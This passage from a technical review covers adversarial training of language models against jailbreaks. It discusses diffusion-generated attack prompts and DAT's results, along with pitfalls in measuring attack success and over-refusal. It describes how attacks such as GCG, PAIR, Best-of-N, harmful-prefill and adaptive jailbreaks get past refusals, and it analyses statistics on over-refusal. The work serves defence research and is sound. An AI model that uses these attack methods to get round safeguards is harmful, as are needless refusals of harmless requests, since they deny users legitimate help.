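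The two errors correspond to two kinds of attack. Some prompts exploit quirks in one model, as GCG's strings usually do. Others lead up to a harmful answer in a natural way, and these tend to work on many models because the models learned from much the same text. Hu and colleagues created attacks against Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models, two of which had undergone robustness training. Prompts from a diffusion language model transferred to these models much better than those from GCG or Best-of-N, and were also more varied.

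### Distributional Adversarial Training

An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a request. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so a developer can give it an answer and leave a blank where the request should be. Hu and colleagues build their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), on this ability:

1. They take the opening of a harmful answer for each harmful behaviour in the training half of *HarmBench*.
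2. LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, writes 1,000 requests that could have led to that answer.
3. The defender replies to each request, and the StrongREJECT rubric scores the replies. The 16 requests that draw the most harmful replies go into the training set, which has 1,600 in total.
4. The defender trains on these requests while CAT's adversary perturbs their embeddings.

The training objective is

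$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D,\; x \sim g(x \mid h)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p(h \mid x+\delta) - \log p(r \mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{ret}}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of harmful answers, $g$ is the diffusion model and $r$ is a refusal. The first term is the sum of CAT's toward and away losses. The second measures how far the model's predictions $p$ on the retain set $D_{\text{ret}}$ have moved from the original model's predictions $p_0$. Hu and colleagues also removed CAT's cut-offs and put no effective limit on the size of the perturbations, so only the number of search steps limits the adversary. They made the same changes to the version of CAT that they compare with DAT.

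### Testing the fidelity assumption

Hu and colleagues prove that training on generated requests can stand in for training on real ones if the generator is faithful enough. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the same risk as $R_{\text{pop}}$ with requests from the diffusion model. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the average distance between the real and generated requests for a harmful answer is at most $\varepsilon$, then

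$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of requests. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The result follows by averaging over the answers, because for any one answer the average loss under the two distributions differs by at most $2M$ times their distance.

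The bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is small. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it is $2M$, and any two numbers between $-M$ and $M$ differ by at most that much anyway. If the generator never produces the wordings that make up 30% of real requests, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.3.

Hu and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is small without measuring it. Training a classifier to tell real requests from generated ones could test this assumption. If its accuracy is $a$ on equal numbers of each, the total variation distance between them is at least $2a - 1$, so 90% accuracy would mean a distance of at least 0.8. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on pictures in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, and even a four-layer network distinguished generated pictures from real ones almost perfectly. The distance was therefore close to 1, yet the generated pictures made good training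 data.

Total variation is too strict for this purpose because it treats two nearly identical pictures as completely different. Sehwag and colleagues prove a similar bound with a distance that depends on how much the generated pictures would have to change to match the real ones. A comparable bound for text would need a measure of how close two requests are in meaning.

Filtering is a further problem because, even with a perfect diffusion model, keeping only the top 1.6% of its requests would put the training distribution at a distance of 0.984 from the real one. Filtering might bring a poor generator's requests closer to those that really lead to harmful answers, but nobody has measured that either. The loss also has no fixed bound $M$ once the cut-offs are gone. Hu and colleagues point out that clipping the loss would supply one, but their training objective doesn't clip it.

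Finally, the theorem compares averages over whole distributions, while the model trains on 16 requests per behaviour. Sehwag and colleagues count the error from a finite sample as a separate penalty. The theorem gives a reason to try generated requests, but it can't show that DAT has closed the gap.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

Hu and colleagues tested each defence on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The worst-case attack success rate is the share of these requests for which at least one attack succeeded. The strongest attack used 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model.

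| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Worst case | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| Latent training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
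| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT's worst-case rate is less than half that of the next-best method. Both its generated requests and its perturbations matter. Without the perturbations, the model resisted diffusion prompts but not Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a prompt, such as scrambling letters. CAT, which uses the perturbations without the generated requests, resisted Best-of-N but not diffusion prompts.

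However, almost all of DAT's lead comes from the diffusion prompts, and the same kind of generator produced DAT's training data. The worst case also includes sampling 1,000 replies to each unaltered request, which succeeded 2% of the time against DAT and never against CAT. Without the diffusion prompts, the worst case is at most 18% for DAT, 17% for CAT and 10% for MixAT, based on adding up the success rates of the other attacks. DAT has no clear advantage on this model against attacks that don't resemble its training data.

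PAIR is the best independent test of rewording in the table. It succeeded against DAT on five fewer requests than against CAT, but five more than against MixAT. Hu and colleagues cite changes of tense and translation as examples of the problem, but they test neither. The results show that the earlier methods left a large gap in coverage, but they are weaker evidence that DAT has closed it for wordings that a diffusion model rarely generates.

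The results for Qwen2.5-14B were similar, with worst-case rates of 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT. PAIR succeeded 14% of the time against CAT and never against DAT.

### Which generated requests help

Two smaller experiments suggest that the choice of requests matters. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of different requests per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion prompts fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed around 40%. The 22% is lower than the 32% in the main table for the same attack, perhaps because the models in this experiment were somewhat more likely to refuse.

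They then trained one model on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 requests for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. The first resisted 78% of attacks and the second 39%. Even a model trained on one effective request per behaviour resisted 46%. The defender already handled the ineffective requests, so training on them added little. Some of them may also have drifted away from the harmful topic, and training the model to refuse those would be a mistake.

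### The price in over-refusal

DAT and CAT both lowered XSTest compliance on Llama-3-8B from 66% to 46%, so the generated requests added robustness on this model without adding over-refusal. On Qwen, compliance fell from 74.8% to 46.4% with DAT and to 54.4% with CAT, so the generated requests may have made over-refusal worse on that model.

The starting figure of 66% is surprisingly low. *MIXAT* reported 98% for the same untrained Llama, so the two papers probably ran or scored the test differently. Comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons between papers, but even there the training wasn't perfectly matched, since DAT used half of CAT's learning rate on Llama and gave the retain set more weight.

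A developer can choose a milder setting by changing $\lambda$ or the number of attack steps. Hu and colleagues report that when they tuned DAT to keep compliance close to the original model's, it still resisted diffusion prompts about as well as the earlier methods. This protection would be modest, because the earlier methods failed against most of those prompts.

### From more requests to more replies

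DAT varies the requests but still teaches the model only a few fixed refusals. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) forced a DAT-trained Qwen to begin with the first words of a harmful answer, and found that it often went on to help or produced broken text instead of refusing. Recovery examples, which start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, address this weakness. The developer fixes the openings of these examples in advance, whereas Akhondzadeh and colleagues use openings that the model writes itself.

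One method compares two copies of the model. The student receives a jailbreak and writes a reply. The teacher, a frozen copy, receives the same request without the jailbreak, sometimes with an instruction to refuse it, and predicts the next token at each point in the student's reply. If a judge considers the reply harmful, training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. The student therefore learns to break off the harmful replies it tends to write. A similar comparison on ordinary requests limits other changes to the student's behaviour.

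The trained model refused or deflected more often than the DAT model after harmful openings of every length tested. The method also had a lower worst-case attack success rate than DAT on two models, although over-refusal remained a problem.

### More data for robust image classifiers

Research on images had already shown that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that correctly classified essentially all the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures in its training set. It correctly classified 87% of new pictures without an attack, but only 47% with one.

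They explain the gap with a simple model in which each class is a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. They set the overlap so that one example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by a fixed amount, any learning algorithm needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For a small colour picture with 3,072 values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

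A classifier built from few examples has a small error in each of its weights, and an attacker can exploit all these errors at once. Averaging over more examples shrinks them. But the result depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also describe a data model with nearly black-and-white inputs, where a simple non-linear classifier needs no extra examples. Nobody has proved a comparable result for refusals.

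Generated pictures can supply the extra examples. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added pictures from a diffusion model to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and kept the training time the same. Accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% without generated pictures to 58.9% with 100,000, 63.4% with a million and 64.5% with 50 million. A larger network, trained for longer with 50 million generated pictures, reached 70.7%. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still treat this recipe as the state of the art. In their ImageNet tests, adding 4 million generated pictures raised one network's accuracy under attack from 49.4% to 54.3%.

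The importance of picture quality is less settled. Wang and colleagues got 57.8% from a million crude pictures and 63.4% from a million good ones, and Bartoldson and colleagues also found that better pictures gave better results for the same amount of computation. But Sehwag and colleagues found that the standard score for picture quality did not predict which generators would help most, and Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the main reason generated pictures work.

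Wang and colleagues also had an advantage over DAT because their generator produced pictures of every class, each labeled with the class they had asked for. DAT generates only requests that the model should refuse. For requests it should answer, DAT uses ordinary conversations from the retain set, which contain few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A diffusion model could also write requests to fit harmless answers on sensitive topics. Training on those might recover some of the lost XSTest compliance, but Hu and colleagues didn't try it.

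## Measuring robustness and over-refusal after training

In Hu and colleagues' comparison, DAT had the lowest worst-case attack success rate, but almost all of its lead came from one attack that resembles its training data. A lower rate can therefore mean that a data set made the model safer, or only that the test resembles the training data. To find out which, a developer can test the model with new attacks, new topics and a different judge. If the gain persists and the model doesn't refuse more harmless requests, the data improved the model.

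### Counting the requests that any attack can break

Suppose a developer tries three attacks on the same ten harmful requests, and each attack succeeds on one request, a rate of 10%. These invented results show how much depends on the overlap:

| Overlap | Attack A breaks | Attack B breaks | Attack C breaks | Broken by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Request 1 | Request 1 | Request 1 | 10% |
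| Partial | Request 1 | Request 1 | Request 2 | 20% |
| None | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | 30% |

A real attacker can try all three and needs only one to work, so the last column is the one that matters. If the separate rates are $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, the worst-case rate $W$ lies in the range

$$\max_i a_i \;\le\; W \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i a_i\Big)$$

Where it falls in that range depends on which requests each attack broke, so nobody can work it out from the separate rates alone.

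*MIXAT* calls this metric the "At Least One" attack success rate. When it tested a CAT-trained Zephyr, no single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 70%. Models trained with MixAT did much better, but the abstract reports a worst-case rate below 20%, while the detailed results include 25% for Llama-3-8B and 52.5% for Mistral 7B.

Different settings of one attack can also break different requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two families of attack on three models and found that the percentage of requests broken by at least one setting was 18 to 33 points higher than the percentage broken by the best single setting.

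Adding attacks can only raise a worst-case success rate, so worst-case rates are comparable only if the testers used the same attacks and allowed the same number of attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three measures that papers often call by the same name: average success over repeated attempts, success on at least one of $N$ attempts, and success by at least one of several attacks. If three out of ten attempts succeed on every request, the average is 30% and the rate of success on at least one of the ten attempts is 100%.

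### Adapting the attacks to the trained model

Old attacks can miss weaknesses that remain after training, as Samvelyan and colleagues found when they ran a new search against their trained model. *MIXAT* reports that PAIR prompts written against the original Zephyr succeeded on 15% of requests when tested on a CAT-trained version, while new PAIR prompts written against the trained model succeeded on 55%. For GCG, the success rates were 2.5% and 12.5%.

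Training can also hinder one kind of attack without making the model much safer. Many automated attacks try to make the model begin its reply with a stock phrase of agreement taken from a public data set. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measured how probable such an opening was in reply to a harmless request for a blog post about a software library. Models trained with circuit breakers, CAT or latent adversarial training gave the opening an extremely low probability, probably because their training data contained similar openings as examples of what to avoid. An attack that aims for this phrase will struggle against these models, even if they would comply using a different opening. R2D2 fits this pattern. It resisted attacks that aim for the stock phrases better than it resisted PAIR, which depends on them much less.

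Researchers have not tested most published defences against attacks adapted to them. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), they commonly test a defence on a fixed set of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. The paper's main finding is that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, get past it.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have had similar success with commercial systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that experts need more and more time to find them for some models and some categories of harm. A success rate alone would not show this improvement. If testers break one model in ten minutes and another in ten hours, the success rate is 100% for both, so the time or computation an attack needs is worth reporting too.

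### Chat templates and contaminated benchmarks

Knowledge tests missed R2D2's refusals because researchers ran them without the chat template, a fixed format that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that safety tests did use the template, although real users can't turn it on or off. Some tests can't detect refusals at all, because they compare the probabilities of listed answers instead of having the model write a reply.

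*MIXAT* ran the MMLU knowledge test with and without the template. Without the template, R2D2 scored 56.1% and the ordinary Zephyr scored 56.2%, so R2D2's training seemed not to have harmed its performance. With the template, R2D2 scored 47.8% and Zephyr scored 55.6%.

The template also affects how often attacks succeed. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 77% of requests with the template that Meta recommends, on 85% with a popular software library's default template and looser filtering of the attack's tokens, and on 47% without a system prompt. In a separate test on Llama 2, failing to account for a single invisible token cut GCG's success from 91% to 63%, which would make the model look more robust than it is.

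Contamination inflates a model's test score because the training data included the test. Hu and colleagues warn against comparing circuit breakers' XSTest scores with those of other methods, because the training data for circuit breakers contained XSTest. Removing exact copies isn't enough if the training and test requests come from the same generator or share the same grammar. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixed, separate sets for training and testing, with new test sets released regularly, such as every quarter.

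### Small samples and lucky runs

Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The main tests in *MIXAT* and by Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 requests. By the same method, 4 successes out of 40 give an interval from 2.8% to 23.7%, and an attack that never succeeds on 40 requests could still have a true success rate as high as 8.8%.

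Beyer and colleagues also checked OpenAI's claim that o1 resisted jailbreaks better and over-refused less than its competitors. They estimated from a published chart that o1 had answered 232 of XSTest's 250 safe questions and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 222. To compare two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions each, with average $\bar p$, they computed

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)/n}} = \frac{0.928 - 0.888}{0.0259} \approx 1.55$$

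Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 12% of the time, so the public benchmark alone doesn't establish that o1 over-refused less. Beyer and colleagues accept OpenAI's overall conclusion because OpenAI also used larger internal test sets.

Their calculation treats the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same questions. Comparing the results question by question can detect smaller differences. Suppose Claude refused 14 questions that o1 answered, and o1 refused 4 that Claude answered. The gap is still 10 questions, but two equally good models would split 18 disagreements at least this unevenly only about 3% of the time.

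Evaluations use small sets of harmful requests partly because attacks take so much computing time. *MIXAT* estimates that running GCG on 240 requests would take six days on one processor for each model tested. A small set can also be enough when the effect is large. Small sets are harder to justify in tests of over-refusal, where each question needs only one reply. Beyer and colleagues suggest extending XSTest or using CoCoNot, a public collection that includes 1,306 harmless requests, many of them similar to XSTest's.

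Testing on more questions doesn't remove the randomness in running an attack or training a model. *MIXAT* reports three runs of PAIR against the same CAT-trained Zephyr on the same 40 requests, which succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time. PAIR's rise from 15% to 55% with fresh prompts is therefore less certain than it looks. When the researchers trained with MixAT three times using different random seeds, the resulting models answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the safe questions in XSTest. A developer who trained one model on each of two equally good data sets could therefore see a gap of 25 points.

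### One answer per request

Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives essentially the same reply every time. Deployed chat models usually sample their replies, and users can ask again. If each reply is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harmful reply in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

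With $p = 0.01$, this is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, a judge using StrongREJECT's rubric flagged no replies as harmful. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary sampling setting, the judge flagged at least one reply as harmful for half of the requests, though some of these may be judging errors.

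Over-refusal needs a different measure from robustness because an attacker can discard 99 refusals and use the one harmful answer, while an ordinary user will often give up after one refusal. For harmless requests, the average refusal rate over several sampled replies is therefore more useful than whether the model ever refuses.

Changing the number of attempts allowed can also reverse the ranking of attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request led DeepInception by 32 percentage points under the original settings. When they limited both attacks to five candidate replies, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack ran, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

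### Judges that disagree

Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training text. Its success rate was 96% when measured by a search for refusal phrases, the highest of eight attacks, but 2.7% when measured by the rubric judge, the lowest. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies they reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English.

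A judge's bias affects the ranking of models only if it differs between them. Beyer and colleagues compared StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge with HarmBench's on more than 5 million replies and found that the gap between them varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so changing the judge can change which defence looks best. In the comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an automated judge rated about 88% and 79% of replies as safe, a highly significant difference, while human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, which is not significant.

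*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. Precision was about 22% in the paper's labelled data, so a reported rate of 40% would become about 9%. Precision varies with the attack and the model, so each combination needs its own human labels. The correction does not account for harmful replies that the judge missed. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking at least 100 replies by hand for every new attack or defence.

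These problems make figures from different papers hard to combine. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 is 60% in Xhonneux and colleagues' table and 7.5% in *MIXAT*, though both used 40 requests from HarmBench. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on rates that don't measure the same thing.

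### What over-refusal means in ordinary use

Test sets contain far more harmful requests than ordinary traffic does. Suppose that 0.1% of one million requests are harmful, and that a model refuses 95% of those and 0.4% of the rest:

| Requests | Number | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 3,996 | 995,004 |

Although the model is right about more than 99% of all requests, about four out of five of its refusals are mistakes.

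If new training data raises the share of harmful requests refused to 99% and doubles over-refusal to 0.8%, the model refuses 40 more harmful requests and 3,996 more harmless ones, or about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. This may be worthwhile if the potential harm is severe, as with requests about biological weapons, but it probably isn't if the 40 requests ask for rude jokes.

An XSTest score can't replace the 0.4% in this calculation, because XSTest contains only look-alikes. If look-alikes make up 1% of harmless traffic and the model refuses 20% of them, they add about 2,000 false refusals per million requests. A developer needs a sample of real traffic to estimate the total. XSTest is still useful for finding the kinds of questions the model gets wrong.

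### A fair comparison of two data sets

To find out which of two data sets is better, a developer should train the same starting model on each and keep everything else as similar as possible:

- **Equal compute.** The total should include generating, filtering and judging the requests as well as training on them. For defences that add work to each reply, it should also include the running cost, which *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measures alongside over-refusal and accuracy.
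- **The same seed requests.** Otherwise, one method may win because its seeds covered more topics, not because it generated better examples from them.
- **Held-out attack families and topics.** New examples from the generator that supplied the training data don't count as held out.
- **Equal over-refusal.** Almost any method can gain robustness by refusing more.

Results for Llama-3-8B in *MIXAT* show why the last condition matters. A publicly released model trained with latent adversarial training had a worst-case rate of 40% and answered 63.6% of safe XSTest questions. The MixAT model had a worst-case rate of 25% but answered only 40% of those questions, so neither model is better on both measures. To compare the methods, a developer could strengthen the retain set's influence on MixAT until both models answered the same share of harmless questions, then compare their worst-case rates.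 This adjustment isn't necessary if one model is already better on both measures.

Hu and colleagues meet much of this standard. They matched the number of weight updates, took their training and test requests from different benchmarks, and plotted robustness against XSTest compliance at several settings. But that plot shows robustness to diffusion prompts, which don't count as held out for DAT. Matching the updates also doesn't account for the work of writing and scoring about 100,000 candidate requests to find the 1,600 used for training.

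*MIXAT* reports each method's cost but does not equalise costs in its main comparison. A further experiment on Zephyr comes closer to an equal comparison by including a shorter version of CAT that uses MixAT's training schedule without the rewrites. MixAT did better than this version on both measures, with a worst-case rate of 15% rather than 75%, and it answered 74% of safe XSTest questions rather than 45.6%. Even the lowest XSTest score from MixAT's three training runs was well above 45.6%. The tests also included PAIR and GCG, which this version of MixAT had not trained on. This is good evidence that adding the rewrites helped Zephyr, though the test had only 40 harmful requests.

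*Reasoned Safety Alignment* tests robustness and over-refusal well, using three judges, three sets of harmless requests and four attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Yun and colleagues' comparison of attackers and OpenAI's tests of GPT-Red's training data are incomplete because neither reports over-refusal rates.

Kim and Kim's experiment on refusal wording is among the cleanest comparisons of training data because they changed only the replies. Llama's over-refusal differed greatly, but its resistance to jailbreaks hardly changed, so the difference in over-refusal didn't come from trading away that resistance.
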